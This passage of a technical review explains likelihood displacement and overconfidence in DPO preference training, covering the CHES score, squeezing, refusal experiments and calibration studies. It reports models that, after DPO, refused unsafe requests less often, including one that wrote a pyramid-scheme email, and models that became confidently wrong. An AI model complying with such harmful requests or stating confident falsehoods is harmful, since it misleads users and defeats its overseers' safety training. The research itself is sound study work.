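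Razin and colleagues show, again for one-token answers, that other training examples can worsen the drop in the preferred answer's probability, even though they aren't necessary for it. An example can do this by rejecting the token preferred for this prompt. An example with two unrelated tokens can also do it if, under this prompt, the model already gives that example's preferred token a higher probability than its rejected one. Training then shifts still more probability to the unrelated preferred token. This requires the hidden embeddings of the two prompts to have a positive inner product, which was true of every pair of prompts in the part of Persona they checked.

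The decline under DPO also seems to be steeper after a longer SFT stage, an earlier finding that Ren and Sutherland (2024) confirmed in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes one possible reason. The average of log (p / p_ref) over responses that the reference model writes equals minus a KL divergence. It is zero when DPO begins, and any departure from the reference model's distribution makes it negative. If SFT has taught the reference model to reproduce the preferred responses exactly, those responses must therefore become less likely on average.

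The fall is not inevitable, although the argument was originally used to conclude that it is. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses 50%, and training changes this to 80% and 20%. The log ratio averaged over the reference model's responses is now −0.22, but if the first response is always the preferred one, the preferred response has become more likely. The conclusion holds only if the preferred responses are a fair sample of what the reference model writes, but they are usually the better ones. Even with a fair sample, the preferred responses in the training data can become more likely if the model memorises them.

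In the one-token experiments, DPO made the correct word more likely in Yuan and colleagues' sentiment task, but it made "Yes" less likely in all three of Razin and colleagues' models when the rejected answer was "No". The preferred word can therefore become less likely even when the two words have opposite meanings. The result depends on how a particular model represents the two words, which is hard to predict without examining the model's internals.

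### Measuring similarity in longer responses

In a response of many tokens, the model computes a hidden embedding at every position. Razin and colleagues extended their theorem to this case and derived from it the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one. The score is the dot product of H_w and H_l minus the squared length of H_w. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. If H_w is (3, 1) and H_l is (5, 2), the score is 17 − 10 = 7. If H_l is (1, 2) instead, the score is 5 − 10 = −5.

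The CHES score has the same form as the gradient entanglement condition for a fall in the preferred response's likelihood, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. The two are closely related because the gradient with respect to the output weights consists of hidden embeddings multiplied by prediction errors. In the exact formula, these errors give each pair of positions a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients were mostly positive in practice, and CHES sets them all to one. Computing the score takes only one forward pass over the data and no gradients.

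To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaFarm by CHES. From each ranking they took the 512 pairs with the lowest scores, the 512 with the highest, and 512 around each of the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They ran DPO on each subset separately, with three runs per subset on UltraFeedback.

For all three models, ranking the UltraFeedback subsets by CHES gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. The preferred responses became much less likely after training on the highest-scoring pairs and more likely after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO as the loss.

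Two simpler measures of similarity did not reliably predict displacement: edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of the two final hidden embeddings. Preferred likelihoods mostly rose in subsets chosen by these measures, whatever their percentile. A small edit distance can cause displacement, as the sentiment task shows, but edit distance is a poor predictor in general chat data, where most pairs differ by far more than a word.

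Some of the success of CHES may come from length. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have positive inner products (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. The high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, and the low-scoring pairs a longer preferred one. The test didn't compare CHES with the difference in length, so we can't tell how much CHES adds to it. A length effect would fit with gradient entanglement, since a longer response usually has a larger gradient, but it would be less interesting than a finding about meaning.

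The view that similar pairs cause displacement has persisted. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats pairs as noisy when the model represents their two responses similarly. It suggests that these pairs may still hold useful information, even if a loss based on the likelihood gap is the wrong way to extract it.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland start from a different part of the update, the part that lowers the likelihood of the rejected response. When a gradient step lowers one token's score, it raises the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the score of the most likely one increases the most. In this example, the step has size 1 and acts directly on the scores of four tokens.

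| Token | Start | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, nearly halves the probabilities of B and C and moves the difference to A. If A is pushed down instead, every other token gains. Ren and Sutherland call the first outcome the squeezing effect. They prove that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. They add that the squeeze tends to be stronger when the model is already confident in one token and when the rejected token is less likely.

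This matters for DPO because the rejected responses often come from people or other models, so they may be unlikely under the model from the start of training. DPO's weight also falls slowly. With β = 0.1, the log-likelihood gap must widen by 20 nats before the weight drops from 0.50 to 0.12. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes squeezing to these unlikely rejected responses, or "easy negatives", which still produce large gradients although their loss is small.

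Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the likelihoods of responses outside the training data, including rewordings of the preferred and rejected responses. Under DPO, all of these likelihoods fell. The likelihoods of rewordings of the preferred response fell faster than that of the preferred response itself, which received a direct upward push from training.

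To find where the missing probability went, they fed the model the preferred response and recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, compared with a rise from −130 to −90 in the log-likelihood of the preferred response during SFT. The increase in this total shows that the model became much more confident in its next-token predictions, but not that any particular complete response became more likely. Each prediction follows the preferred response's text up to that point, so the most likely tokens need not form a sentence when put together.

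They also tried to weaken the squeeze by running SFT on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one would no longer be unlikely. The other responses then lost probability more slowly. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. Both figures had been just under 50% before DPO. These results support the proposed cause better than the likelihood curves alone, because they show that a change aimed at it had the expected effect.

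Squeezing can't explain displacement when the hidden embeddings are fixed, because a preferred token can't lose probability in that setting. Razin and colleagues point out that the push on the rejected token comes with an equal pull on the preferred one. In the table, suppose B is the preferred token and D the rejected one. The pull on B lowers the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, which exactly cancels the boosts from the push on D. B's score therefore rises by 1 and D's falls by 1, and B's probability goes from 0.15 to 0.33.

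The objection is sound for single tokens, but the two forces cancel only if they act in the same context. Once two long responses diverge, the pull acts after the words of the preferred response and the push after those of the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the balance then depends on how strongly each context influences the other. That influence again depends on shared parameters and hidden embeddings, so squeezing is at best part of the explanation.

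Squeezing can also happen without displacement. Jian and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on correct and incorrect answers to "11 × 12 = ?", leaving out the model's most likely answer, which was not among the preferred ones. That answer gained probability, as the squeezing effect predicts, but so did the correct answers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing. It is clearer to use "displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's likelihood and "squeezing" for one possible cause. The paper's contribution is to trace squeezing to prediction errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

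In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that Ren and Sutherland's proof covers one step of the push in isolation, and that the effect may not persist over a whole training run, once the pull is present and the model has changed. They took the responses that a finished DPO model wrote and measured, at each earlier checkpoint, whether the pull alone and the push alone would have made those responses more likely.

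With Pythia-2.8B trained on UltraFeedback, the pull accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers on new prompts of the same kind, while the push didn't consistently move it in that direction. On prompts from HH-RLHF, the push moved the model away from its final answers early in training and towards them later. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late shift. If squeezing mainly determined what a DPO model ends up writing, the push should have moved the model towards its final answers on both kinds of prompt. The experiment didn't measure the likelihood of the preferred training responses, so it doesn't show whether squeezing contributes to the fall in that likelihood.

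### What the objective rewards

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, ask whether the fall could be part of what DPO optimises. They start from the RLHF objective but apply its penalty to the compared responses only:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β Σ p(y | x) log (p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x))

where the sum runs over the responses to prompt x that appear in the data. They prove that this objective leads to exactly the same DPO loss as the original. But its optimum is very different. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as a compared response, the compared response ends up with at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference likelihood. This applies to preferred and rejected responses alike. The condition is easy to meet, because almost every possible response lies outside the data.

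The 37% comes from the shape of the penalty. Let t be a response's likelihood divided by its reference likelihood. Each response adds a term proportional to t log t, which is zero at t = 1, negative below that, and lowest at t = 1/e, or about 37%. A full KL divergence can't be negative, because the positive terms always add up to at least as much as the negative ones. But this penalty includes only the compared responses, so making them less likely than the reference does makes it negative, which lowers the loss.

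Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.20, the rejected one 0.10, and a third response, which isn't in the data, 0.70. Their rewards are 1, 0 and about 2.26. At the optimum, the preferred response has a probability of 0.074, the rejected one 0.014, and the third 0.91. The ratio of the preferred response's likelihood to the rejected one's still rises by a factor of e, as it should for a reward difference of 1.

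Pipano and three colleagues, all of whom also worked on *C2-DPO*, extended the result to a broad family of penalties in 2026. For each penalty, the bound depends on where the penalty function reaches its minimum. If the minimum is at t = 1 or above, the bound does not force the compared responses to lose probability, which suggests a way to design losses that resist displacement.

This explains less of the fall than it seems to. The original RLHF objective leads to the same loss, and its optimum has no such bonus. The DPO loss has the same value at both optima because their reward differences are the same, so minimising it doesn't push the model towards the bonus. The result explains why the loss doesn't prevent a fall, but the updates must be what starts one. Asadi and colleagues also found that DPO can restrain a model more than the restricted penalty would suggest. When they trained a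 seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, a larger β kept it closer to the reference model even on text it generated itself.

### Which responses go into the pairs

The remaining possible cause is the data. According to a theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a gradient step makes a response more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the model's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it wins fewer. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons would therefore become less likely once the model predicts 80%.

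Most preferred responses appear in only one pair and win it, so their observed win rate is 100%. The model's predicted win rate is always lower, and the theorem implies that these responses should keep gaining probability. When Kim and colleagues trained for one step on a single pair, the preferred response did become more likely, but after one step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses were less likely. They attribute the difference to responses with related meanings, whose updates affect one another. Their formula for the change in a response's probability contains only that response's own gradient, so it leaves out the interaction that Yuan and colleagues describe.

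The single-pair experiment ran for only one step, which is too short to reveal a fall like the one in the "No" and "Never" example, which starts from a slope of zero. This may explain why its result seems to contradict that of Razin and colleagues, who trained for longer on one prompt and found that the preferred answer became less likely.

The explanations disagree most sharply about whether a model should train on its own responses. Ren and Sutherland's account implies that it should, because a rejected response that the model wrote itself seldom has a low likelihood, so pushing it down causes less squeezing. Razin and colleagues' account implies a risk, because two answers from the same model often resemble each other. Their safety experiment supports the second view. Two chat models trained on their own answers to unsafe requests, and the preferred answers became less likely. Both answers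 were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. When the same models trained on answers from a varied set of other models, labelled by people, the preferred answers became more likely. The two datasets differed in more than their source, so this doesn't refute squeezing, but it does show that sampling from the model doesn't prevent the preferred response from becoming less likely when the two answers are nearly the same.

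## Where does the lost probability go, and when does it do harm?

Other responses gain whatever probability the preferred and rejected responses lose in total. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing. They call it catastrophic if those responses are much worse. The DPO loss doesn't favour the benign kind. As *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out, it has no explicit signal to raise good responses that are missing from the comparisons, so whether they gain depends on how the model generalises.

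In the one-token experiments, the lost probability went to different tokens as training progressed. After five steps of training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of the opposite answer, "Yes", had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25 the largest gain was 0.90, for a variant of the right answer, "no" in lower case with a space before it. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" had gained 0.86 by step 100, so the drop in its probability must have been temporary. The harm can therefore depend on when training stops. DPO usually runs for only one or a few epochs, so the early stage may be the one that matters.

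### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then tested unsafe requests, for which good and bad responses are easy to tell apart. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and trained on 85% of them. The two chat models they trained, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most of these prompts. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model decided which were refusals. If only one response was a refusal, it was labelled as preferred. Otherwise the reward model PairRM chose between the two, though choosing at random gave similar results.

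After one epoch of DPO with β = 0.1, both models refused less often, even though the training data was meant only to teach refusal. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. This is the opposite of what safety training often does, which is to make models refuse more and become somewhat less helpful.

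For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. One of these prompts was a request for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme, which Llama wrote after DPO. The preferred response was a refusal to write the email, the rejected one was a refusal to help with a pyramid scheme, and both ended with the same offer to help with something else.

When both responses in a preference pair are refusals, the label gives information about wording but not about whether to refuse. Because the two refusals are so similar, both lose probability, and other refusals like them probably do too. That probability has to go to other kinds of responses, many of which comply with the request.

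This explanation is incomplete. Razin and colleagues also trained the models only on pairs of two compliant responses, and the refusal rates dropped again. Much of the probability lost by the paired responses evidently went to other compliant responses rather than to refusals, where one might have expected it to go. Similarity is a better guide to whether the preferred response will lose probability than to which responses will gain it. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to describe in general which responses will gain.

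### Three remedies and their effect on refusals

Razin and colleagues tried three separate ways to prevent the drop. First, they added to the loss an SFT term on the preferred response. Second, they replaced the models' own responses with SORRY-Bench's human-labelled responses from a varied set of models. Third, they filtered the original data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The normalisation was meant to stop the filter from simply selecting pairs by length.

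The table shows the average change in the log-likelihood of the preferred responses over three runs.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled responses | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, and by more than with the SFT term |

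Training on the filtered pairs made Llama's preferred refusals about a trillion times less likely, while adding the SFT term made them far more likely. Yet the model trained on the filtered pairs refused more often than the one trained with the SFT term. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant response tend to have the lowest CHES scores, and training on them makes compliance less likely. The probability that one refusal loses can then go to other refusals, which is benign displacement.

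The comparison between filtering and the SFT term is fair and, if anything, favours the SFT term, because Razin and colleagues chose the term's weight to maximise refusals on the training prompts. The result for the human-labelled responses is harder to interpret because every pair in that set had one refusal and one compliant response, and the learning rate was five times lower. The variety of models may therefore not be the cause.

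Filtering discards a lot of data. Five percent of the training set is fewer than 20 pairs, and refusal rates dropped again when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15%. A trainer who already knows which responses are refusals could discard the same-kind pairs without computing a score. CHES would be more useful where no such labels exist, but Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by it improves general instruction following.

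*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also reports a benefit from selecting pairs: DPO safety training of Llama-3.1-8B worked better on 5,406 filtered contrastive pairs than on the larger original dataset. The filtered pairs may have been better in several ways, so this result is stronger evidence for careful selection in general than for CHES.

### Where probability goes in ordinary chat data

Most chat responses are neither clear refusals nor clear compliance, so the evidence about where the probability goes is less direct. *Rethinking DPO* found that the combined likelihood of the preferred and rejected responses declined gradually under DPO, and inferred that responses unlike the training data became more likely, including irrelevant ones. It argues that close variants of the two responses probably became less likely too, as Ren and Sutherland found for rewordings of the preferred response.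 But a prompt can have many good answers that resemble neither response in the pair, so moving probability to responses unlike the data is not necessarily harmful.

In a small example from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of a response absent from the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that this set-up is extreme, because only one response to each prompt is preferred and all the others count as equal, and suggests that the problem may not be severe in practice. It also proves that if the reference model gives zero probability to a response absent from the data, DPO keeps it at zero. This offers little protection in a language model, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. The example shows that DPO can raise the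 probability of responses absent from the data, but not how often it does so with real data.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that when Pythia-410M was trained on HH-RLHF, probability moved to outputs the model was already confident in, an effect called squeezing. Whether this does harm depends on how good those outputs are, and they may be acceptable if SFT has already taught the model to answer well.

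In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred responses less likely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and measured how much each token's log-probability changed. Most changes lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the token that fell furthest in each response typically fell by about 10, which made it about 22,000 times less likely. A few of these outliers accounted for a significant part of the drop in whole responses' likelihood.

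Suppose a response of 200 tokens loses 20 nats. If the loss is spread evenly, every token becomes about 10% less likely. If instead two tokens lose 10 nats each, the model avoids those two tokens and its other 198 predictions stay the same. That could be an improvement if the two tokens were poor choices. But a concentrated loss can also do harm, because a refusal can depend on a single token. A model that no longer begins with "I cannot" may begin with the requested email.

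### When a higher likelihood is worse

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that keep preferred responses likely write better, as they should if displacement were always harmful. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with seven and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to that of SLiC-HF, and tried six settings for each. During training they measured the average log-likelihood per token of held-out preferred responses. They then used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and several other models.

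The best answers came at moderate likelihoods. For both model sizes, a curve with one bend predicted the win probability against GPT-3.5-Turbo with about a quarter less error than a straight line. An extra parameter always reduces the error somewhat, but a quarter is a lot. The widest gap between preferred and rejected responses didn't give the best results either, and under DPO and IPO, very wide gaps often went with worse answers after the first 1,000 steps.

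Shi and colleagues attribute the early improvement to diversity, since models with lower likelihoods used more varied phrases across prompts. To detect when this goes too far, they suggest monitoring the ten most likely next tokens. Under DPO and IPO, probability first spread more evenly among the ten, then became more concentrated again. The answers often began to get worse at this turning point. In their interpretation, other plausible tokens first catch up with those of the preferred response and then overtake them. Under the hinge loss, the spread kept growing, but the ten tokens together lost probability, so the model picked unlikely tokens more often. A trainer could use these signals to stop before displacement becomes harmful, although they don't identify the responses that gain probability.

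For factual recall, by contrast, models that gave the preferred responses a higher likelihood also answered more accurately on two sets of trivia-style questions, NaturalQuestionsOpen and TriviaQA. Grading the answers with GPT-4o instead of a word-matching score showed a similar trend. So the same drop in likelihood might improve open-ended answers and damage factual ones. But these are correlations across runs with different settings. A small β, for instance, lets the whole model move further from its starting point, and that drift could lower both the likelihoods and the recall.

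### Reasoning

The evidence from mathematics is similarly mixed. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several solutions to a problem, then raises the likelihood of the correct ones and lowers that of the incorrect ones. They sampled eight solutions per problem, made a single update and measured how the likelihood of the correct solutions changed. Some became only slightly more likely, and others less likely. The incorrect solutions to these problems were often nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format, so they shared much of their content with the correct solutions, as two refusals do with each other.

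When training no longer pushed down the probability of incorrect solutions, the correct ones became much more likely for many problems. But when Deng and colleagues trained Qwen-Math-1.5B this way, its average performance was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO. It worked better to reduce the push only on the tokens that did most to hold back the correct solutions, which improved results in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Displacement seemed to reduce these models' accuracy somewhat, but they also learned something useful from the incorrect solutions.

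*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that call a search tool. Its theorem implies that correct actions gain less probability, or lose it, when incorrect actions have similar embeddings or are already unlikely under the model. This combines the similarity that Razin and colleagues emphasise with the unlikely rejected responses that Ren and Sutherland blame for squeezing.

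### Larger models

The refusal experiment shows that displacement can defeat the purpose of training, but not how often this happens in much larger models. It used models with two and eight billion parameters, a few hundred unsafe prompts and the highest learning rate at which training remained stable. Developers of much larger models train on many kinds of prompt at once and may take precautions, such as the SFT term that Shi and colleagues note was used for Llama 3.1 and Nemotron. Razin and colleagues don't claim that the failure is universal, and they take DPO's success at general instruction following as a sign that displacement is often benign there. Their Gemma result is still a standard example of the danger, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cited it in 2026.

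There is better evidence that too much preference training can hurt models of various sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and found consistent signs of over-optimisation, in which further training on the objective makes the output worse. Computing costs prevented tests on larger models, but Shi and colleagues' results extend the pattern to 35 billion parameters. However, over-optimisation can have causes other than displacement.

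Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared OLMo 2 models before and after DPO. After DPO, the models complied much more often with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one.

Goodfire traced much of the change in the smaller model to the labels, although the result looks like the refusal experiment at a larger scale. In the training pairs most closely associated with the behaviour, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Removing 30,000 such pairs from a dataset of 378,000 and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the same number of pairs reduced them by 78%. Swapping labels leaves the two responses just as similar, so it should have helped much less if similarity had been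 the main cause. Displacement may have contributed to the harmful responses that remained, but Goodfire didn't measure it.

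## Does preference training make a model's confidence less reliable?

When the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, another answer gains it, and that answer may be wrong. A model's probabilities are a reliable measure of confidence if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers with a probability of 0.95 are right 95% of the time. In open models, calibration usually gets worse between pretraining and the finished chatbot. DPO, SFT and reinforcement learning all contribute to the decline.

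DPO also predicts which of two responses people will prefer, using the sigmoid of the difference between their implicit rewards. This prediction can be accurate even if the model's confidence in its answers is not, and vice versa.

### Computing the calibration error

With a model's answers sorted into bins by confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

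Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The table uses results for the small model Qwen3-4B after DPO, from *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026). The model answered questions from TriviaQA, and the researchers then asked it whether each answer was correct. Its confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The researchers used ten equal bins. The table merges neighbouring bins whose errors have the same sign, which doesn't change the result.

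| Share of answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 10% | 0.294 | 0.418 | 0.124 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.168 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.188 + 0.1 × 0.124 + 0.5 × 0.168 = 0.172. The model was too confident on half of the questions and not confident enough on the other half.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its errors. This model got 53% of the questions right, so it would have an ECE of about zero if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.53. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5, and this model scored 0.851.

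### What SFT fits and what DPO fits

Suppose a model can't tell the questions in some group apart. They all have the same two possible answers, and the first is right for 70% of the questions. If p is the probability the model gives the first answer, SFT on the right answers minimises −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This loss is lowest at p = 0.7, so the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

If we then train the model with DPO on pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the first answer wins 70% of the pairs, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. This difference makes the predicted preference exactly 70%. But with β = 0.1, the ratio of the two answers' likelihoods must grow by a factor of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, from its reference value. If the reference model gave the first answer a probability of 0.7, the trained model gives it 0.9999. With β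 = 1, it would be 0.84.

DPO's optimum can be badly overconfident even if the preference labels have the right frequencies. The RLHF objective has the same optimum when its rewards match those preferences, so it can be overconfident too.

Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for why pretrained models are calibrated also stops applying under DPO. Shifting probability away from overconfident answers lowers the SFT loss but may not lower the DPO loss. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, and the instruction-tuned ones were not reliably calibrated, whichever way they answered. Those models had gone through various kinds of post-training, so the result can't be attributed to DPO specifically.

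Xie and colleagues also point out that DPO fits the probabilities of preferences, not answers, and conclude that it must make the model overconfident in preferred answers. That holds in the two-answer example, where the probabilities add up to one, but not in general, because the gap between the preferred and rejected answers can widen while the preferred answer loses probability.

### Do predicted preferences match people's choices?

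DPO has no finite optimum for a pair labelled once, so a flexible model that trains for long enough will become overconfident about preferences too. It will give the labelled preference a probability of nearly 100% even where only 60% of people would agree with the label.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple calibration check for reward models, which also works with implicit rewards. The evaluator computes σ of the reward difference for each held-out pair, sorts these predictions into ten bins, and compares each bin's average with the share of pairs in which people chose the first response. The order within each pair should be random, because if the preferred response always came first, the observed share would be 100% in every bin.

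There is little direct evidence on how DPO models do on this check. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) trained reward models and DPO models on the same comparisons of summaries, in the same order, but it plots calibration only for the reward models. For DPO, it reports that accuracy on held-out pairs had dropped by the final evaluation, at three model sizes and with four random seeds. The drop could be a sign of overfitting, but accuracy doesn't measure how far off the predicted percentages are.

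Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that preference training typically pushes the preferred response's share of the pair's combined likelihood above the share of people who prefer it. This claim concerns plain likelihoods, not predicted preferences. In the two-answer example, the first answer's likelihood share is 0.9999, while the predicted preference is 70%, which is correct. The claim looks doubtful for long responses, since trained models often give the preferred response a lower likelihood than the rejected one.

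In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to β. They argue that a fixed β treats all preferences as equally strong, so they average the predicted preference over a learned distribution of β. For example, if the log-likelihood gap is 30 larger than under the reference model, the predicted preference is 95% with β = 0.1. If β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, the average prediction is 82%.

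The criticism is a little too strong, because the reward difference can vary from pair to pair even with a fixed β. Even after averaging over β, a pair labelled once has no finite optimum. Imai and colleagues report better win rates and wider likelihood gaps, but neither result shows that predicted preferences match people's choices. *Cal-DPO* calibrates the scale of the implicit rewards rather than the model's confidence that it is correct.

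### Confident errors after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, the largest comparison of confidence with correctness, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its length-normalised likelihood was at least 0.95. Each base model made 38 to 104 such errors, and each tuned model made 560 to 2,061. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.02 to 0.10 for the base models and 0.26 to 0.40 for the tuned models.

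Some of this increase is because the tuned models were confident more often, including when they were right. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, from 3–4% to 11–26%. The ECE figures probably overstate the problem, since length-normalised likelihood isn't a probability. For example, a three-token answer that scores 0.95 has a likelihood of 0.86.

The chat format explains more of the increase in confident errors than Huang and colleagues suggest. They attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights. But when they removed the chat format from the prompts, Mistral-7B's confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864, compared with 63 for the base model. By that count, the format accounts for about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, about two thirds for Qwen3-8B and about 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. The weights still matter, because without the format the tuned models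 made four to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

Huang and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, to separate the effects of each training stage. Correct and wrong answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so length is unlikely to explain the differences.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
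|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

SFT quadrupled the number of confident errors, and DPO then more than doubled it. SFT trains a model to match the frequencies in its training data, which may not hold for trivia questions. The last stage rewarded answers that passed an automatic check and used no preference pairs, so a model can become more overconfident without a contrastive loss.

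Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish that DPO is the cause either. It starts from the fact that DPO's loss has no finite optimum for a pair labelled once, and applies this to a fact the model hasn't learned. They conclude that the model becomes certain of its top answer, but the gap between two compared responses can be wide without such certainty, because a third response may hold most of the probability. SFT on a single answer has no finite optimum either. They reply that the variety of human text restrains SFT, but that argument concerns the data rather than the loss.

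### Confident style, over-training or the loss?

One rival explanation is that preference data reward sounding confident. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took two copies of the same answer and added a stated confidence score of 0 to 3 to one and 7 to 10 to the other. A reward model and the implicit reward of a DPO model both favoured the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

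Leng and colleagues then built pairs that favour high stated confidence after good responses and low stated confidence after bad ones. DPO with these pairs had a lower ECE than standard DPO without losing accuracy. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) similarly uses pairs in which both responses make the same claims but one corrects the confidence attached to them. With suitable pairs, DPO can therefore improve calibration. But both approaches adjust the confidence a model states in words, which can differ from the probability it gives an answer.

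Over-training has a clearer effect on probabilities. Huang and colleagues ran DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 3,000 preference pairs. The model made 1,615 confident errors before training, 1,630 after one epoch and 2,409 after eight. By the tenth epoch the count had dropped to 2,137, but accuracy had fallen from 47.8% to 42.9%. One epoch added few confident errors, perhaps because the model was already very overconfident. A smaller β led to more of them after one epoch, with 1,701 at β = 0.05 compared with 1,595 at β = 0.2. This fits the two-answer example, in which a smaller β makes the optimum more extreme.

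They also trained with a capped loss, in which a pair stops contributing once its implicit reward difference passes a ceiling. The ceiling is at most 3.8, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 98%, and is lower where the reference model is uncertain. With the same data, ten epochs produced 1,480 confident errors and left accuracy at 47.6%. Much of the damage from over-training therefore depends on the loss continuing to reward a wider gap. ECE was still 0.363, compared with 0.410 for standard DPO, so the cap prevented further harm but did not make the model well calibrated.

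Xie and colleagues provide the best comparison of losses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps with SFT, DPO or GRPO, using the same 35,000 examples from seven benchmarks. DPO used the SFT answers as the preferred responses.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

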